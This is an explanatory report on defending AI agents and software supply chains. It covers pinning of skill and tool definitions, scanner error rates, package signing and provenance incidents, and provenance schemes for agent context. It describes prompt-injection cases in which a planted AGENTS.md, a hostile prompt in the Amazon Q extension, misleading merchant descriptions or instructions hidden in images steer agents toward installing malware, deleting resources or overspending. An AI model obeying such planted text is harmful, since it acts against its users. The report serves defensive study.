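| Chance that a source is hostile at first contact | Hostile after a year without pins | With perfect pins | Share that pins stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16%, as in the large survey | 2.4 | 0.06 | 97% |
| 1%, the invented figure | 2.7 | 0.4 | 85% |
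| 12%, as on ClawHub in early February | 6.9 | 4.8 | 30% |

This assumes that users pick sources at random. Careful users would do better, and users who follow a malicious skill's advertising would do worse.

### An instruction file that nobody remembered adding

In October 2026 a security company found a hostile AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but a coding agent following its instructions tried to install a known malicious npm package. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how the company's software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. Nobody knew how the file had got there, although the company showed that a website could have put it in the folder.

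Forever Security sells protection against such attacks, and this is only one case. But the circumstances don't seem unusual, because about half of its customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder. The company points out that people normally check an instruction file when they first work in a folder and trust it afterwards. That habit doesn't protect them from a file that appears later in a folder they already trust.

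Whether a pin would have helped depends on what the client does when it finds no pin. A client that automatically trusts new files would have stored the hostile file's hash and continued. A stricter client would have kept the file out of the context until somebody approved it, and a user who didn't remember adding it would have had a good reason to refuse. The stricter rule means more approval prompts, but it seems worthwhile for instruction files because most projects have few of them.

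### Trying out an unfamiliar tool

An agent could also test a new tool before relying on it. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works with TRUST-BENCH, a benchmark of 1,970 episodes. In each episode, the agent makes three trial calls to an unfamiliar tool, then proposes a final action with real consequences, and a defense decides whether to allow it. In the malicious episodes, the tool seems plausible during the trial and does harm only if the final call meets hidden conditions. Each malicious episode has a harmless counterpart whose tool looks the same from outside.

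A pin on the tool's definition would match throughout. The other defenses did very differently:

| Defense | Malicious final calls accepted | Harmless final calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A general language-model judge | 100% | 0% |
| Keyword rules | 93.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, with the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| VISTA-Guard, the researchers' own system, best version | 4.2% | 5.0% |

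VISTA-Guard summarizes the trial calls as a set of warning signs, such as mismatched results, and a model trained on such episodes evaluates these signs together with the final call. The trial calls provided useful information, since a version given only the final call rejected 89% of harmless calls.

On two other benchmarks with unfamiliar kinds of tools, VISTA-Guard accepted only 2.4% of the malicious calls but rejected 25.5% of the harmless ones. A more basic concern is that a hostile tool in these tests can show warning signs before the last call. In one example from the paper, two of the three trial calls reported that a checksum had changed. A tool that behaved perfectly until the last call would leave much less to detect. The episodes are also artificial, with a fixed number of trial calls and no attacker who adapts to the defense.

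### What a pin on a hostile copy can still do

A pin that fails to stop an attack can still help afterwards. If investigators publish the hash of a malicious skill, every client that has pinned its skills can quickly check its records to see whether and when it accepted that copy. Without those records, a user may know only that a skill of that name was once installed. A client that saves the text as well as the hash also preserves the evidence if the author later replaces the malicious version with a clean one.

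If users heed a pin's alarms, a rug pull no longer works, so the attacker has to put the hostile text in the first copy. Scanners, researchers and suspicious users can then find it for as long as it stays up. The attacker also has to write it before learning much about the victim.

This advantage is limited. A server can still send different first copies to different users, unless clients compare what they received. An attacker can also commit to a definition early and delay the harmful behavior, as the tools in TRUST-BENCH show.

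Finally, pins make careful checks at first contact practical. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) describes a scanner that keeps a hash of each known instruction file and examines only files that are new or have changed. It had to inspect 116 files on its first run, but has none to inspect on a day when nothing changes. People can also spend half an hour checking a skill more easily if they don't have to do it again every week.

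### Human review of the first copy

People may be poor at spotting hostile instructions even when they know they are reviewing a file. Skila AI reports on a study in which researchers planted malicious instructions in 500 README files, the introductory documents that come with software projects. Fifteen experienced developers reviewed some of the files. None identified the attacks, and more than half flagged nothing.

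Although the group had only fifteen people, the result still rules out a high success rate. If 18% of developers could spot such instructions, all fifteen would miss them only about one time in twenty. The files resembled ordinary setup instructions, which are full of commands to install and run things, so hostile instructions were hard to pick out. There is less reason for a weather tool's description to mention private files, so a hostile sentence there should be easier to notice. However, none of this evidence measures how well people review tool definitions.

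### What scanners catch

Simple pattern matching misses more than half of the known attacks on tool definitions. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 configurations, 11 of which used popular agent frameworks. They also wrote a scanner that searches descriptions for suspicious patterns, as security guides recommend. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Workloft's scanner caught all 20 of its test attacks and raised no false alarms on 42 real tools, but its makers wrote those attacks.

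None of the 12 configurations checked descriptions for hostile text or compared them with the previous version. Almost all the protection came from the models. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of tests with Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. So a resistant model is a much better defense at first contact than this kind of scanner, at least against attacks that don't adapt to it.

Skill scanners that use a language model do better than pattern matching. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills:

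| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security, rules only | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |

ClawHub also runs two of the other scanners in the study, so the first row shows only part of its defense. The most accurate combination, in the last row, costs about a tenth of a cent per skill. With GPT-5.4, the same scanner costs about 50 cents per skill and blocks far more harmless skills.

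Other tests give broadly similar results. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) presents a scanner that found 95% of the malicious skills in one benchmark and flagged 7% of the harmless ones. In *RuntimeTickets* (2026), two well-known scanners missed 66.7% and 46.7% of malicious skills when they used only their fixed rules, without their language models. Google Cloud also finds that scanners that look for known signatures often miss malicious instruction files.

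Many of the scanners' false alarms concerned ordinary access to passwords or local files. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it. When skill-vetter missed a malicious skill, it had usually detected the malicious behavior but classified it as harmless. More rules wouldn't fix that, but better instructions to the model might. When Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompts, its overall score improved in eight of nine tests.

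A scanner with these error rates is much more useful where malicious skills are common. On ClawHub in early February, the best combination would have flagged about 317 of the 341 malicious skills and about 160 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would have been correct. Among the 98,380 skills in the later survey, it would have flagged about 146 malicious skills and more than 6,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 43 would have been correct. ClawHub users may already see too many warnings, because one of its scanners warns against installing 45.8% of the skills there.

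Scanning at first contact and pinning afterwards complement each other well. If skill-vetter's best error rates applied to the 40 invented sources, the results after a year would be:

| Defense | Hostile sources accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| A scan at first contact only | 2.3 |
| Perfect pins only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.03 |

The scan would also wrongly flag two or three harmless sources. The last figure is optimistic because all six scanners are open source, so an attacker can test a skill against them before publishing it.

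### Curated lists and independent references

Most users can't run a careful review, so they rely on a list of sources that somebody else has approved. Being listed may mean very little if the review behind the list was weak. Yang and colleagues report that SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files, runs no scanner. If a company approves 30 skills after reading each one, its list is much stronger evidence that a skill is safe, though nobody seems to have measured how many hostile skills end up on such lists. The list should include a hash of every approved copy, because a name alone would also cover later versions.

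A user can also get the reference hash by a route that the source doesn't control, as Chrome users did when the browser shipped with Google's keys built in. How much this helps depends on who made the first copy hostile.

| Who made the first copy hostile | Does a hash from the author, sent by another route, reveal it? | Does a hash from an independent reviewer reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who altered it on the way to the user | Yes | Yes |
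| A thief who published it from the author's account | Yes, if the thief doesn't control the other route | Yes, if the reviewer approved only the genuine copy |
| The author | No, the hash matches | Only if the reviewer recognized the problem and refused to approve it |

The method in the middle column requires the author to send hashes to every user separately, which is impractical for a popular skill. With a digital signature, each user needs only one authentic key.

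## What signing and provenance have stopped in software packages

A signature is reliable only if its owner keeps control of the signing key. Package registries have therefore begun to add provenance, which is evidence of who produced a package, from what source and by what process. Attacks since 2020 show fairly clearly which intruders signing and provenance keep out.

### Package signatures and Sigstore

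Traditionally, a publisher signs every finished package with one long-lived private key. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires such a signature on every file. The signature doesn't show what went into the package, and a thief who copies the key can sign anything until somebody notices.

npm signs releases too, but with the registry's own key. That signature shows only that the file came from npm, so a release from a stolen account gets the same signature as a genuine one.

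Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, removes the long-lived key. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) outlines the procedure:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing identity. For an automated release, this is usually the identity of a GitHub workflow.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that ties this identity to a temporary key.
3. The publisher signs the package with the temporary key.
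4. Sigstore records the signature in a transparency log, much like the logs for website certificates.
5. The user's program verifies the signature and the log entry, and compares the identity in the certificate with the one it expects.

The comparison in the last step is essential because anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature under their own identity. A project can also search the log for signatures it didn't make.

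### SLSA attestations and The Update Framework

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how software was built. The build platform signs an attestation, a statement that ties the package's hash to the builder, the source repository and the workflow. The format comes from an older project, in-toto (*Agentic process evidence*, 2026). A client checks that the hash matches the package, the signature is valid, and the builder and repository are the expected ones.

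SLSA Build Level 2 requires a hosted build platform and signed provenance. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't influence another or access the signing key. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, according to SLSA (2026).

The Update Framework (TUF) protects the route from the registry to the user. An ordinary signature never becomes invalid just because a newer version exists, so a dishonest mirror can keep sending an old release with a known security hole. TUF prevents this with four kinds of signed files:

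1. The client starts with a root file, which it got with the software. This file lists the keys for everything else and how many signatures each kind of file needs.
2. The client downloads a timestamp file that expires soon. If the mirror sends an old one, the client notices.
3. The timestamp file contains the hash of a snapshot file, which gives the current version of every package list.
4. The package lists contain the size and hash of each package. The client downloads the package and compares.

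A registry can also let developers sign the lists for their own packages with keys they keep offline, so someone who breaks into the registry can't replace those packages.

| Evidence | Whom it stops, if the client checks it | Whom it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Signature with the publisher's key | Someone who alters the package on a mirror | A thief with the key, or someone who altered the program before the publisher signed it |
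| Sigstore signature | The same person, and anyone who signs under another identity | Someone who controls the publisher's account or workflow |
| SLSA build attestation | Someone with a stolen upload token who built the package elsewhere | Someone who gets hostile code into the source or, below Level 3, into the build |
| TUF | A mirror operator who sends altered or outdated files | Someone who can publish a new release as its maintainer |

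### SolarWinds and xz-utils

SolarWinds sells network-management software to companies and governments. In 2020 intruders who had broken into its build system added a backdoor while the system was compiling an update. SolarWinds then signed the update as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The signature was valid and correctly identified the company, but it couldn't reveal a backdoor added before signing.

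SolarWinds is one of the incidents that led people to take build provenance seriously, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Provenance would have helped only if the build platform had kept the intruders out, because a platform they controlled could have signed an ordinary attestation for the backdoored update.

Signing did not stop the xz-utils backdoor because the attacker was a maintainer. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to this widely used compression software for about two years, became a co-maintainer, and published a version with a backdoor in February 2024. Jia Tan signed the release with his own key, which was the right key for the project, so no check on the publisher's identity could have stopped the attack.

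Comparing the release archive with the source repository might have caught the xz backdoor. Part of the code that activated it was in the archive but not in the public Git repository. If the project had required automated builds from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to commit that code there, where other developers could see it. They might still have missed it, because the rest of the backdoor was already in the repository, disguised as test files.

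### Nx and its missing provenance

On August 26, 2025, attackers used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about 6 million installs a week. The malware searched users' computers for sensitive data and posted what it found in public GitHub repositories. The releases stayed up for four hours, according to the project's post-mortem, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025).

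The malicious Nx releases lacked the provenance that earlier releases carried. Strumpflohner writes that this was how the team detected the attack, although he also thanks members of the community for alerting them. Either way, the team could tell from the missing provenance that the packages hadn't come from its release pipeline, so it could look for a leaked token instead.

But npm installed the packages anyway, because it offered provenance as information and didn't require it, even for a package that had always had it. Nx has since made its tools check provenance when they run the latest version of Nx.

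### axios and the second way to publish

The attack on axios in March 2026 left the same kind of trace. The attacker spent about two weeks deceiving the lead maintainer with a fake company, a Slack workspace and a video meeting, and got him to install malware. The malware gave the attacker his npm account credentials, according to the maintainer's post-mortem, quoted in Solar Designer (2026).

The axios project already used trusted publishing for its main line of releases. Trusted publishing lets a registered workflow publish with its own temporary identity, so nobody needs a password or token. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compares npm's records for versions 1.14.0 and 1.14.1. The first had a trusted publisher, but the malicious 1.14.1 had none and came directly from the maintainer's account, whose email address had also changed.

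Trusted publishing didn't prevent the attack because the old way to publish still worked. npm and crates.io, the registry for Rust, let projects refuse uploads that use a token. Of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, that setting would have stopped the 20 that attackers published with a token alone, but none of the 21 that came from a hijacked account, as the axios releases did.

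### A rule that refuses weaker evidence

By the time of the axios attack, one package manager could act on such a difference. Since November 2025, pnpm has offered a setting called `no-downgrade`, which refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. In version 10 of pnpm, a release has a rank $e$ of 2 if it came from a trusted publisher, 1 if it has only provenance, and 0 if it has neither. pnpm refuses release $v$ if

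$$e(v) < \max_{u \text{ earlier than } v} e(u)$$

where "earlier" refers to the date of publication, not the version number. This is trust on first use again, but the pin is the strength of the evidence instead of a hash.

Santos-Grueiro replayed the rule on the 41 releases. It would have refused 17 of them, including all eight Nx releases in his sample and both axios releases. The axios results also show the rule's main weakness:

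| axios release | Published by | Rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14.0 | The project's workflow | 2 | Accept |
| 1.14.1 | The attacker | 0 | Refuse |
| 0.30.3 | The maintainers, by hand | 0 | Refuse |
| 0.30.4 | The attacker | 0 | Refuse |

Maintainers often publish fixes for an older release line by hand, and the rule can't distinguish these from an attack. A user who got tired of the warning about 0.30.3 and exempted all of axios would also have let in 0.30.4. If the rule had compared each release only with others on the same line, it would have accepted both.

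The pnpm setting blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. In 14 cases the cause was a single release, semver 6.3.1, a genuine security fix that a maintainer published by hand in 2023. pnpm reports it as a possible takeover. Of the 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned on the setting, 994 made an exception for this release. Projects can avoid the problem by publishing every fix through their workflow. When pnpm refused a fix published by hand for the uuid package, the project published it again through its trusted publisher five days later, and the new version passed.

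The rule needs evidence from an earlier release to compare with, and most compromised packages have none. Of 1,654 npm packages that attackers had compromised since April 2023, 17.5% had a trusted publisher or provenance on an earlier release. This share is uncertain because a few large campaigns dominate the data. The replay also assumes that attackers don't adapt. Santos-Grueiro estimates that attackers could have got 15 of the 17 releases past the rule by adding evidence, because the rule checks only whether provenance exists, not which repository it refers to.

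A client could also pin the signer's identity, but the certificates include the Git branch or tag, which may be new for every release. Pinning the full identity raised an alarm for 75.8% of the packages with at least two signed releases. Leaving out the branch and tag reduced the share to 13.9%. Santos-Grueiro suggests pinning the repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and keeping the branch in the pin for projects that sign from several branches. Such a pin can supplement the `no-downgrade` rule but can't replace it, because an unsigned release has no signer identity to compare.

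### Malicious releases with valid provenance

On May 11, 2026, an attacker took about six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, which developers use to build websites. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that the malicious versions came through the project's genuine trusted publisher. The attacker had run code inside the release workflow and used the workflow's temporary identity. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from other organizations.

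The attestations accurately recorded that the project's release workflow, on the main branch of TanStack's repository, had built the packages on GitHub's hosted machines. A user who had pinned the builder, repository and workflow would have seen no difference from a normal release. But an attestation doesn't show whether the maintainers intended all the code that ran in the workflow.

Kurmi (2026), whose company detected the attack, described the attestations as Build Level 3. SLSA disputes this, because npm's provenance reaches only Level 2 and the attack depended on a lack of isolation. SLSA says a true Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack by stopping one build from tampering with files that another reused. That seems right for this case, although SLSA is defending its own framework. It acknowledges that Level 3 doesn't ensure that the source code was written with good intentions,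 and doesn't cover the configuration mistake that let the attacker in.

Monitoring could also have helped. Both workflow runs that published the malicious packages ended in failure, and a package published by a failed run is suspicious. SLSA's standard verification tools don't check for this.

TanStack was not an isolated case. Santos-Grueiro counts 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through a project's own trusted publisher.

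| Case | What the attestation correctly showed | Why the code was still hostile |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | TanStack's repository and release workflow | The attacker's code ran inside the workflow |
| Red Hat's cloud services packages, June 2026 | Red Hat's own pipeline published them | The attacker started the pipeline from a compromised GitHub account |
| AsyncAPI, July 2026 | AsyncAPI's own workflows published them | The attacker had compromised the release pipelines |
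| An OpenAPI code generator, 2026 | The project's trusted publisher published it | The attacker misused the publishing workflow |

The last three rows rely on weaker sources. getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat* and White Cloud Security's *AsyncAPI CI/CD Compromise* (2026) are company blog posts, and The CyberSec Guru is a small site. But they describe the same pattern as the better-documented TanStack attack.

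An earlier attack, in 2024, used both routes. Attackers published two malicious versions of ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision, through the project's own workflow, then two more with a token the project hadn't revoked. The second pair lacked the usual attestations, so a rule like pnpm's would have caught only those two.

Trusted publishing checks who published a release but not whether that person meant to, as a Node.js maintainer points out in Adventures in Nodeland. To confirm that intent, npm now offers staged publishing, where the workflow can only submit a release to a queue and a maintainer has to approve it, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*. Since September 2026, the maintainer can't approve it until a malware scan is complete, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

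Staged publishing would have required a person to approve the releases from TanStack's hijacked workflow before users could install them, and 84 unexpected releases in six minutes should have been easy to reject. Staged publishing might not have stopped the axios attacker, who controlled the maintainer's computer as well as his account.

### Rebuilding packages from source

Another check is to rebuild the package independently from its source code and compare the result with the published file. A clean rebuild would not have contained the code that attackers added to SolarWinds' update or TanStack's packages, so the comparison would have revealed it. Outsiders could not have done this for SolarWinds because its source was not public.

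*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often rebuilt packages match the published ones, using 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems. A rebuild counted as a match if it was byte-for-byte identical, if its files had identical contents, or if the only differences were in files and fields that don't affect the code. Depending on the registry, 53–87% of completed rebuilds matched.

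These figures leave out packages that the system couldn't rebuild at all. Depending on the registry, between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages had no valid link to a source repository, and the most common obstacle was finding the exact commit behind a release. Many mismatches occurred because projects hadn't pinned the versions of their build tools and dependencies. Because so many mismatches are harmless, a failed rebuild is weak evidence of an attack, and a registry that blocked every package that failed would block a large share of legitimate ones.

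### The hostile prompt in Amazon Q

Rebuilding a package from source doesn't help if the source contains the hostile material. This happened in July 2025 to the Amazon Q extension for VS Code, which adds an AI coding agent to the editor and had nearly a million installs. The attacker used the compromised extension to deliver a prompt injection.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had given an access token in its build configuration more permissions than it needed. An attacker used the token to add code to the Amazon Q Developer extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that the code contained a prompt to delete files and cloud resources. The extension was supposed to pass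 this prompt to Amazon's command-line agent on startup, but a syntax error prevented that (Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* calls the code "inert").

The attacker added the code on July 13, and Amazon released it on July 17. Somebody noticed suspicious activity on July 23, and a clean version followed the next day. An official release with a hostile prompt was available for six days, and a programming mistake by the attacker seems to have been users' main protection.

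None of the usual checks would have flagged the release. It was official, so a signature from Amazon would have been valid. A build attestation would have correctly listed Amazon's repository as the source, and a user who had pinned the previous version would have seen an ordinary update.

Evidence about the source itself might have helped. The newest version of SLSA includes attestations that record who made a change and whether it passed the review it needed. A release process that required a second person's approval could have rejected the attacker's change, if the token couldn't bypass the rule and the reviewer read the prompt. AWS later published the SHA-256 hash of version 1.84.0 so that users could find and remove it.

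The Nx attack a month later also involved AI agents, as its malware tried to use AI tools already on victims' computers, including Claude and Gemini. The malicious releases at least lacked the provenance that Nx releases usually had, whereas Amazon's release process had handled the hostile prompt like any other change.

### How many packages have provenance, and who checks it

Most packages still have no attestation. Solarin and colleagues found that only 2.0–6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, had one on their latest release. Attestations are much more common on active and popular packages. Among npm packages with at least four releases since April 2024, Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of a random sample. The two studies are compatible because registries contain huge numbers of packages that nobody has updated for years.

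Adoption also varies between registries. Nearly every Maven Central package in Santos-Grueiro's samples had a traditional signature, but only 0.1% of Maven Central releases had a Sigstore signature, compared with 5.9% on RubyGems.

Far less is known about how many users check. pnpm leaves its rule off by default, and the best available figure is that 4,516 public repositories had turned it on by late September 2026. That count excludes private projects, but it is tiny compared with the millions of projects that use npm packages.

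npm users verify attestations with a separate command after installation, as Ledger points out in its guide for developers. That would have been too late for Nx and axios, because their malware ran during installation. pnpm can refuse a package before installing it. It also doesn't run a dependency's installation scripts unless the user has allowed them, according to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. Blocking those scripts should have stopped the malware in both attacks, even without provenance.

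### Prevention, detection and cleanup

Incident reports describe attacks that at least partly succeeded, so they are a poor guide to what signing prevents. None of the attackers in these cases altered a package on its way from the registry to the user. Hashes and signatures may well be the reason, since they make that kind of attack hard.

There is less evidence that provenance prevents attacks. The replays show that pnpm's rule could have blocked the Nx and axios attacks, but the rule didn't exist at the time of the Nx attack, and Datadog's detailed account of the axios attack mentions no install that the rule blocked. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have stopped about twice as many of the reconstructed releases as the rule would have. The rule would have refused all five releases that the wait missed, so the two measures work well together.

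The record supports detection somewhat better, mainly because of Nx. In the other cases, something else raised the alarm:

| Case | Time from release to discovery | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | About nine months | A security company investigated a break-in at its own offices |
| xz-utils | About five weeks | An engineer wondered why logins had become slightly slower |
| Amazon Q | Six days | Somebody noticed suspicious activity |
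| Nx | Under four hours | Reports from the community and the missing provenance |
| axios | About 40 minutes | Outside researchers and users |
| TanStack | About 20 minutes | An outside researcher |

The last figure comes from TanStack's post-mortem, which traeai's *Postmortem* summarizes. TanStack learned of the attack from outsiders, not its own alerts (InfoQ, 2026).

People now discover attacks much faster, probably more because of automated scanning of new releases than because of provenance. The TanStack attack was the fastest to come to light, even though its attestations were valid.

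Provenance didn't speed up the axios cleanup either. npm removed the malicious chalk and debug releases of September 2025 slightly faster than the axios ones, even though chalk and debug had no earlier provenance to compare against and anyone could see that the axios releases lacked a trusted publisher. The axios cleanup was delayed partly because the attacker used the lead maintainer's GitHub account to delete users' warnings, and the colleague who responded first didn't have the rights to lock that account out.

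## Provenance for what an agent reads

In the TanStack attack, the hostile code had valid and accurate provenance. An agent's other inputs have the same problem more often, because many come from people who are allowed to write to the agent's user but not to direct the agent. Who wrote a text, whether anyone has altered it since, and whether the agent may follow instructions in it are therefore three separate questions.

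Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to handle its email. Dana, a real customer, writes from her own account to ask the shop to change the delivery address on her order and to send her the week's full delivery list so that she can share a van with a neighbor. The message has a valid signature from her email provider.

| Dana's request | Did she write it? | Is it unaltered? | May it direct the agent? |
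|---|---|---|---|
| Change the address on her own order | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the shop lets customers do this |
| Send her the full delivery list | Yes | Yes | No, it contains other people's addresses |

Both requests are in the same email under the same signature, so the signature can't distinguish them. The last column depends on the shop's rules, not on anything in the message. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a signed advertisement that arrives unaltered but that the user never asked for. Siu and colleagues make the related point that identically worded requests to delete a file can be routine cleanup or an attack, depending on who issued them and what task the agent is doing.

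### Signing prompts and context

One approach is to sign or hash text as it enters the agent's context. In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose wrapping each piece of text in a tag that shows whether it came from the user or a tool. The tag includes a hash of the text's origin, content and metadata, and they call the result an authenticated prompt. If the text no longer matches its hash, the client can reject it and log the request.

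In one example, an agent collects 1,337 emails for a weekly report, and one of them contains an injection. That email arrives inside a correctly tagged tool result. The model leaves it out of the report only because the context also contains an instruction not to obey outside content. The hash is more useful afterwards, when a company wants to trace which email led the agent to look up which customer data.

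Neelou and colleagues compare the method to signing web requests with a secret key, but they don't specify who would hold such a key. Without one, the hash wouldn't stop a deliberate edit, and SkillFortify's lockfile has the same weakness. They report no test results.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) describe a fuller scheme in *Protecting Context and Prompts*. The agent has a private key and signs every prompt it derives from the user's request. From a request to analyze quarterly sales, for example, it might derive a prompt to search a report for revenue figures. Each derived prompt includes the original request and the signature of the prompt it came from. Tools sign their results with their own keys, and a registry stores the public keys.

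Permissions pass from one prompt to the next. If $A$ is the set of resources a prompt may use and $D$ the set it must not use, then

$$A_{\text{child}} = A_{\text{parent}} \cap A_{\text{tool}} \cap A_{\text{org}}, \qquad D_{\text{child}} = D_{\text{parent}} \cup D_{\text{tool}} \cup D_{\text{org}}.$$

The new prompt may use only what its parent, the tool and the organization all allow, and nothing that any of them forbids. If the original request rules out access to passwords, no later prompt can restore it.

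The scheme also protects the agent's history. Each history belongs to one user or agent (its principal), and nobody else can add to it. After every tool call, the software updates a running hash:

$$H_{n+1} = \text{SHA-256}(H_n \,\|\, \sigma_n \,\|\, r_n)$$

Here $\sigma_n$ is the signature on the tool request, $r_n$ is the result, and $\|$ joins data end to end. If someone later inserts a line claiming that the user is an administrator, the hashes no longer match. A counter prevents anyone from reusing an old signed request.

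Rajagopalan and Rao report that the scheme detected every attack in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. They give an example of each category but not the number of attacks they ran, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 100% detection rate is.

### When the signer has been deceived

These signatures give little protection if the agent itself is deceived. In the furniture shop, Dana's email enters the history as the genuine result of a genuine mail tool, and the hash chain records it correctly. If the agent then decides to send her the delivery list, it signs that prompt with its own key, and every signature and hash is valid. Only the policy can stop the agent from sending the list, and only if somebody thought to forbid it.

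Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method doesn't "verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions", and they consider the need to write good policies its biggest limitation. They also offer an optional check in which a model scores how far an action has drifted from the user's request. This could catch the delivery list, but it again depends on a model's judgment.

An authenticated source can still mislead an agent. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested this with shopping agents using the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which requires three signed documents for a purchase: the user's intent, the merchant's cart and the payment. The merchants had verified identities but could write misleading product descriptions. In one attack, the description made only a factual claim about stock or about how two products were related, and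 contained no instruction. This moved an agent running a Gemini Flash-Lite model from a cheaper item to a more expensive one in 73.3% of trials. The signed cart matched the merchant's listing, so it passed every check.

The attack worked on all seventeen Google models tested, but it succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of the two models from other companies. This suggests that developers can train models to resist such claims.

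Louck and colleagues also built a defense that compares the cart with the listing and ties each lookup of payment details to the session that requested it. The defense blocked, without false alarms, their two other attacks, which relied on injected commands. It can't recognize a misleading factual claim, so it asks the user to confirm any spending that the signed intent didn't authorize.

### Checking where an action's values came from

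A client can let the agent read anything and check origins when the agent acts, instead of certifying text as it comes in. ROPE, the system by Ma and colleagues, does this for tools that change something or send data out, checking the origins of values that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment.

One of their test requests asks the agent to download a document that Lily shared by email and send her a summary. ROPE handles it like this:

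1. Before the agent opens any mail, a language model called the router reads the user's request. It names Lily as a source and decides that the recipient's address may come from her.
2. As the agent works, a program labels each text by origin. It accepts messages from Lily's authenticated address and treats those from strangers as untrusted.
3. When the agent tries to send the summary, a second program looks for the recipient's address in the accepted texts. It finds Lily's address and allows the email.

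If a stranger's email tells the agent to send the summary somewhere else, the new address appears only in untrusted text, so ROPE blocks the call. The stranger can sign the email "Lily" but can't send it from her account, so authentication reveals the impersonation, much as ETDI's signatures would reveal a copied tool.

Formally, ROPE allows a call with sensitive values $x_p$ only if

$$x_p \in \mathrm{Adm}(\pi(p)) \quad \text{for every } p,$$

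where $\pi(p)$ is the rule for the value $p$ and $\mathrm{Adm}$ is the set of values that the rule currently accepts. When a rule names trusted sources, the value must appear in full in one of their texts. The check doesn't use a language model, so an attacker can't get a forbidden value accepted by rewording the injection. A reworded injection can still change which calls the agent attempts.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to change its plan. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time without a defense and 0.3% of the time with ROPE. When there was no attack, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks without a defense, 36.7% with ROPE, and 18.3% with the next-best system-level defense.

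ROPE adds one model call per task and needs a capable model as its router. The main results used Claude Opus 4.8. With cheaper routers, attacks succeeded 1.6–5.8% of the time because those models loosened too many rules. Preventing them from loosening any rule stopped the attacks but reduced task completion to 15.0–18.3%.

Across all the models and both benchmarks, 51 of the standard attacks got past ROPE. In 21 cases, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient the user had approved. Dana's second request would probably succeed for a similar reason. If the shop's owner told the agent to answer Dana's email, ROPE would accept her as a source and her address as a valid recipient, and it generally doesn't restrict the text of a message.

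ROPE also blocks legitimate actions. In one test, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions inside. ROPE blocked the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which it treated as untrusted. Of the 96 harmless tasks that failed after ROPE blocked an action, 83 failed because a value the agent needed appeared only in text that an attacker could have written.

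### Labeling hidden text when a tool decodes it

Origin labels also have to cover text that isn't visible at first. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, study instructions concealed in images, such as the logo in an email signature. A text scanner finds no text in the image, but the instruction enters the agent's context when a tool extracts it.

Their defense, decode-time provenance binding, runs in the MCP software between the agents and their tools. It labels any output from a decoding tool as untrusted and signs the label with a key that the agents never receive. It also keeps its own record of the untrusted text that has entered each agent's context. Before a critical action, such as sending an email, it checks this record and blocks the action unless a person or an authorized policy has cleared the text.

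The separate record protects against the use of a genuine label for something it wasn't issued for. In one test, a compromised agent acted on hidden text but presented a validly signed "trusted" label from an unrelated configuration file. Checking the signature alone would have allowed the action, but the record showed that untrusted text had influenced the agent.

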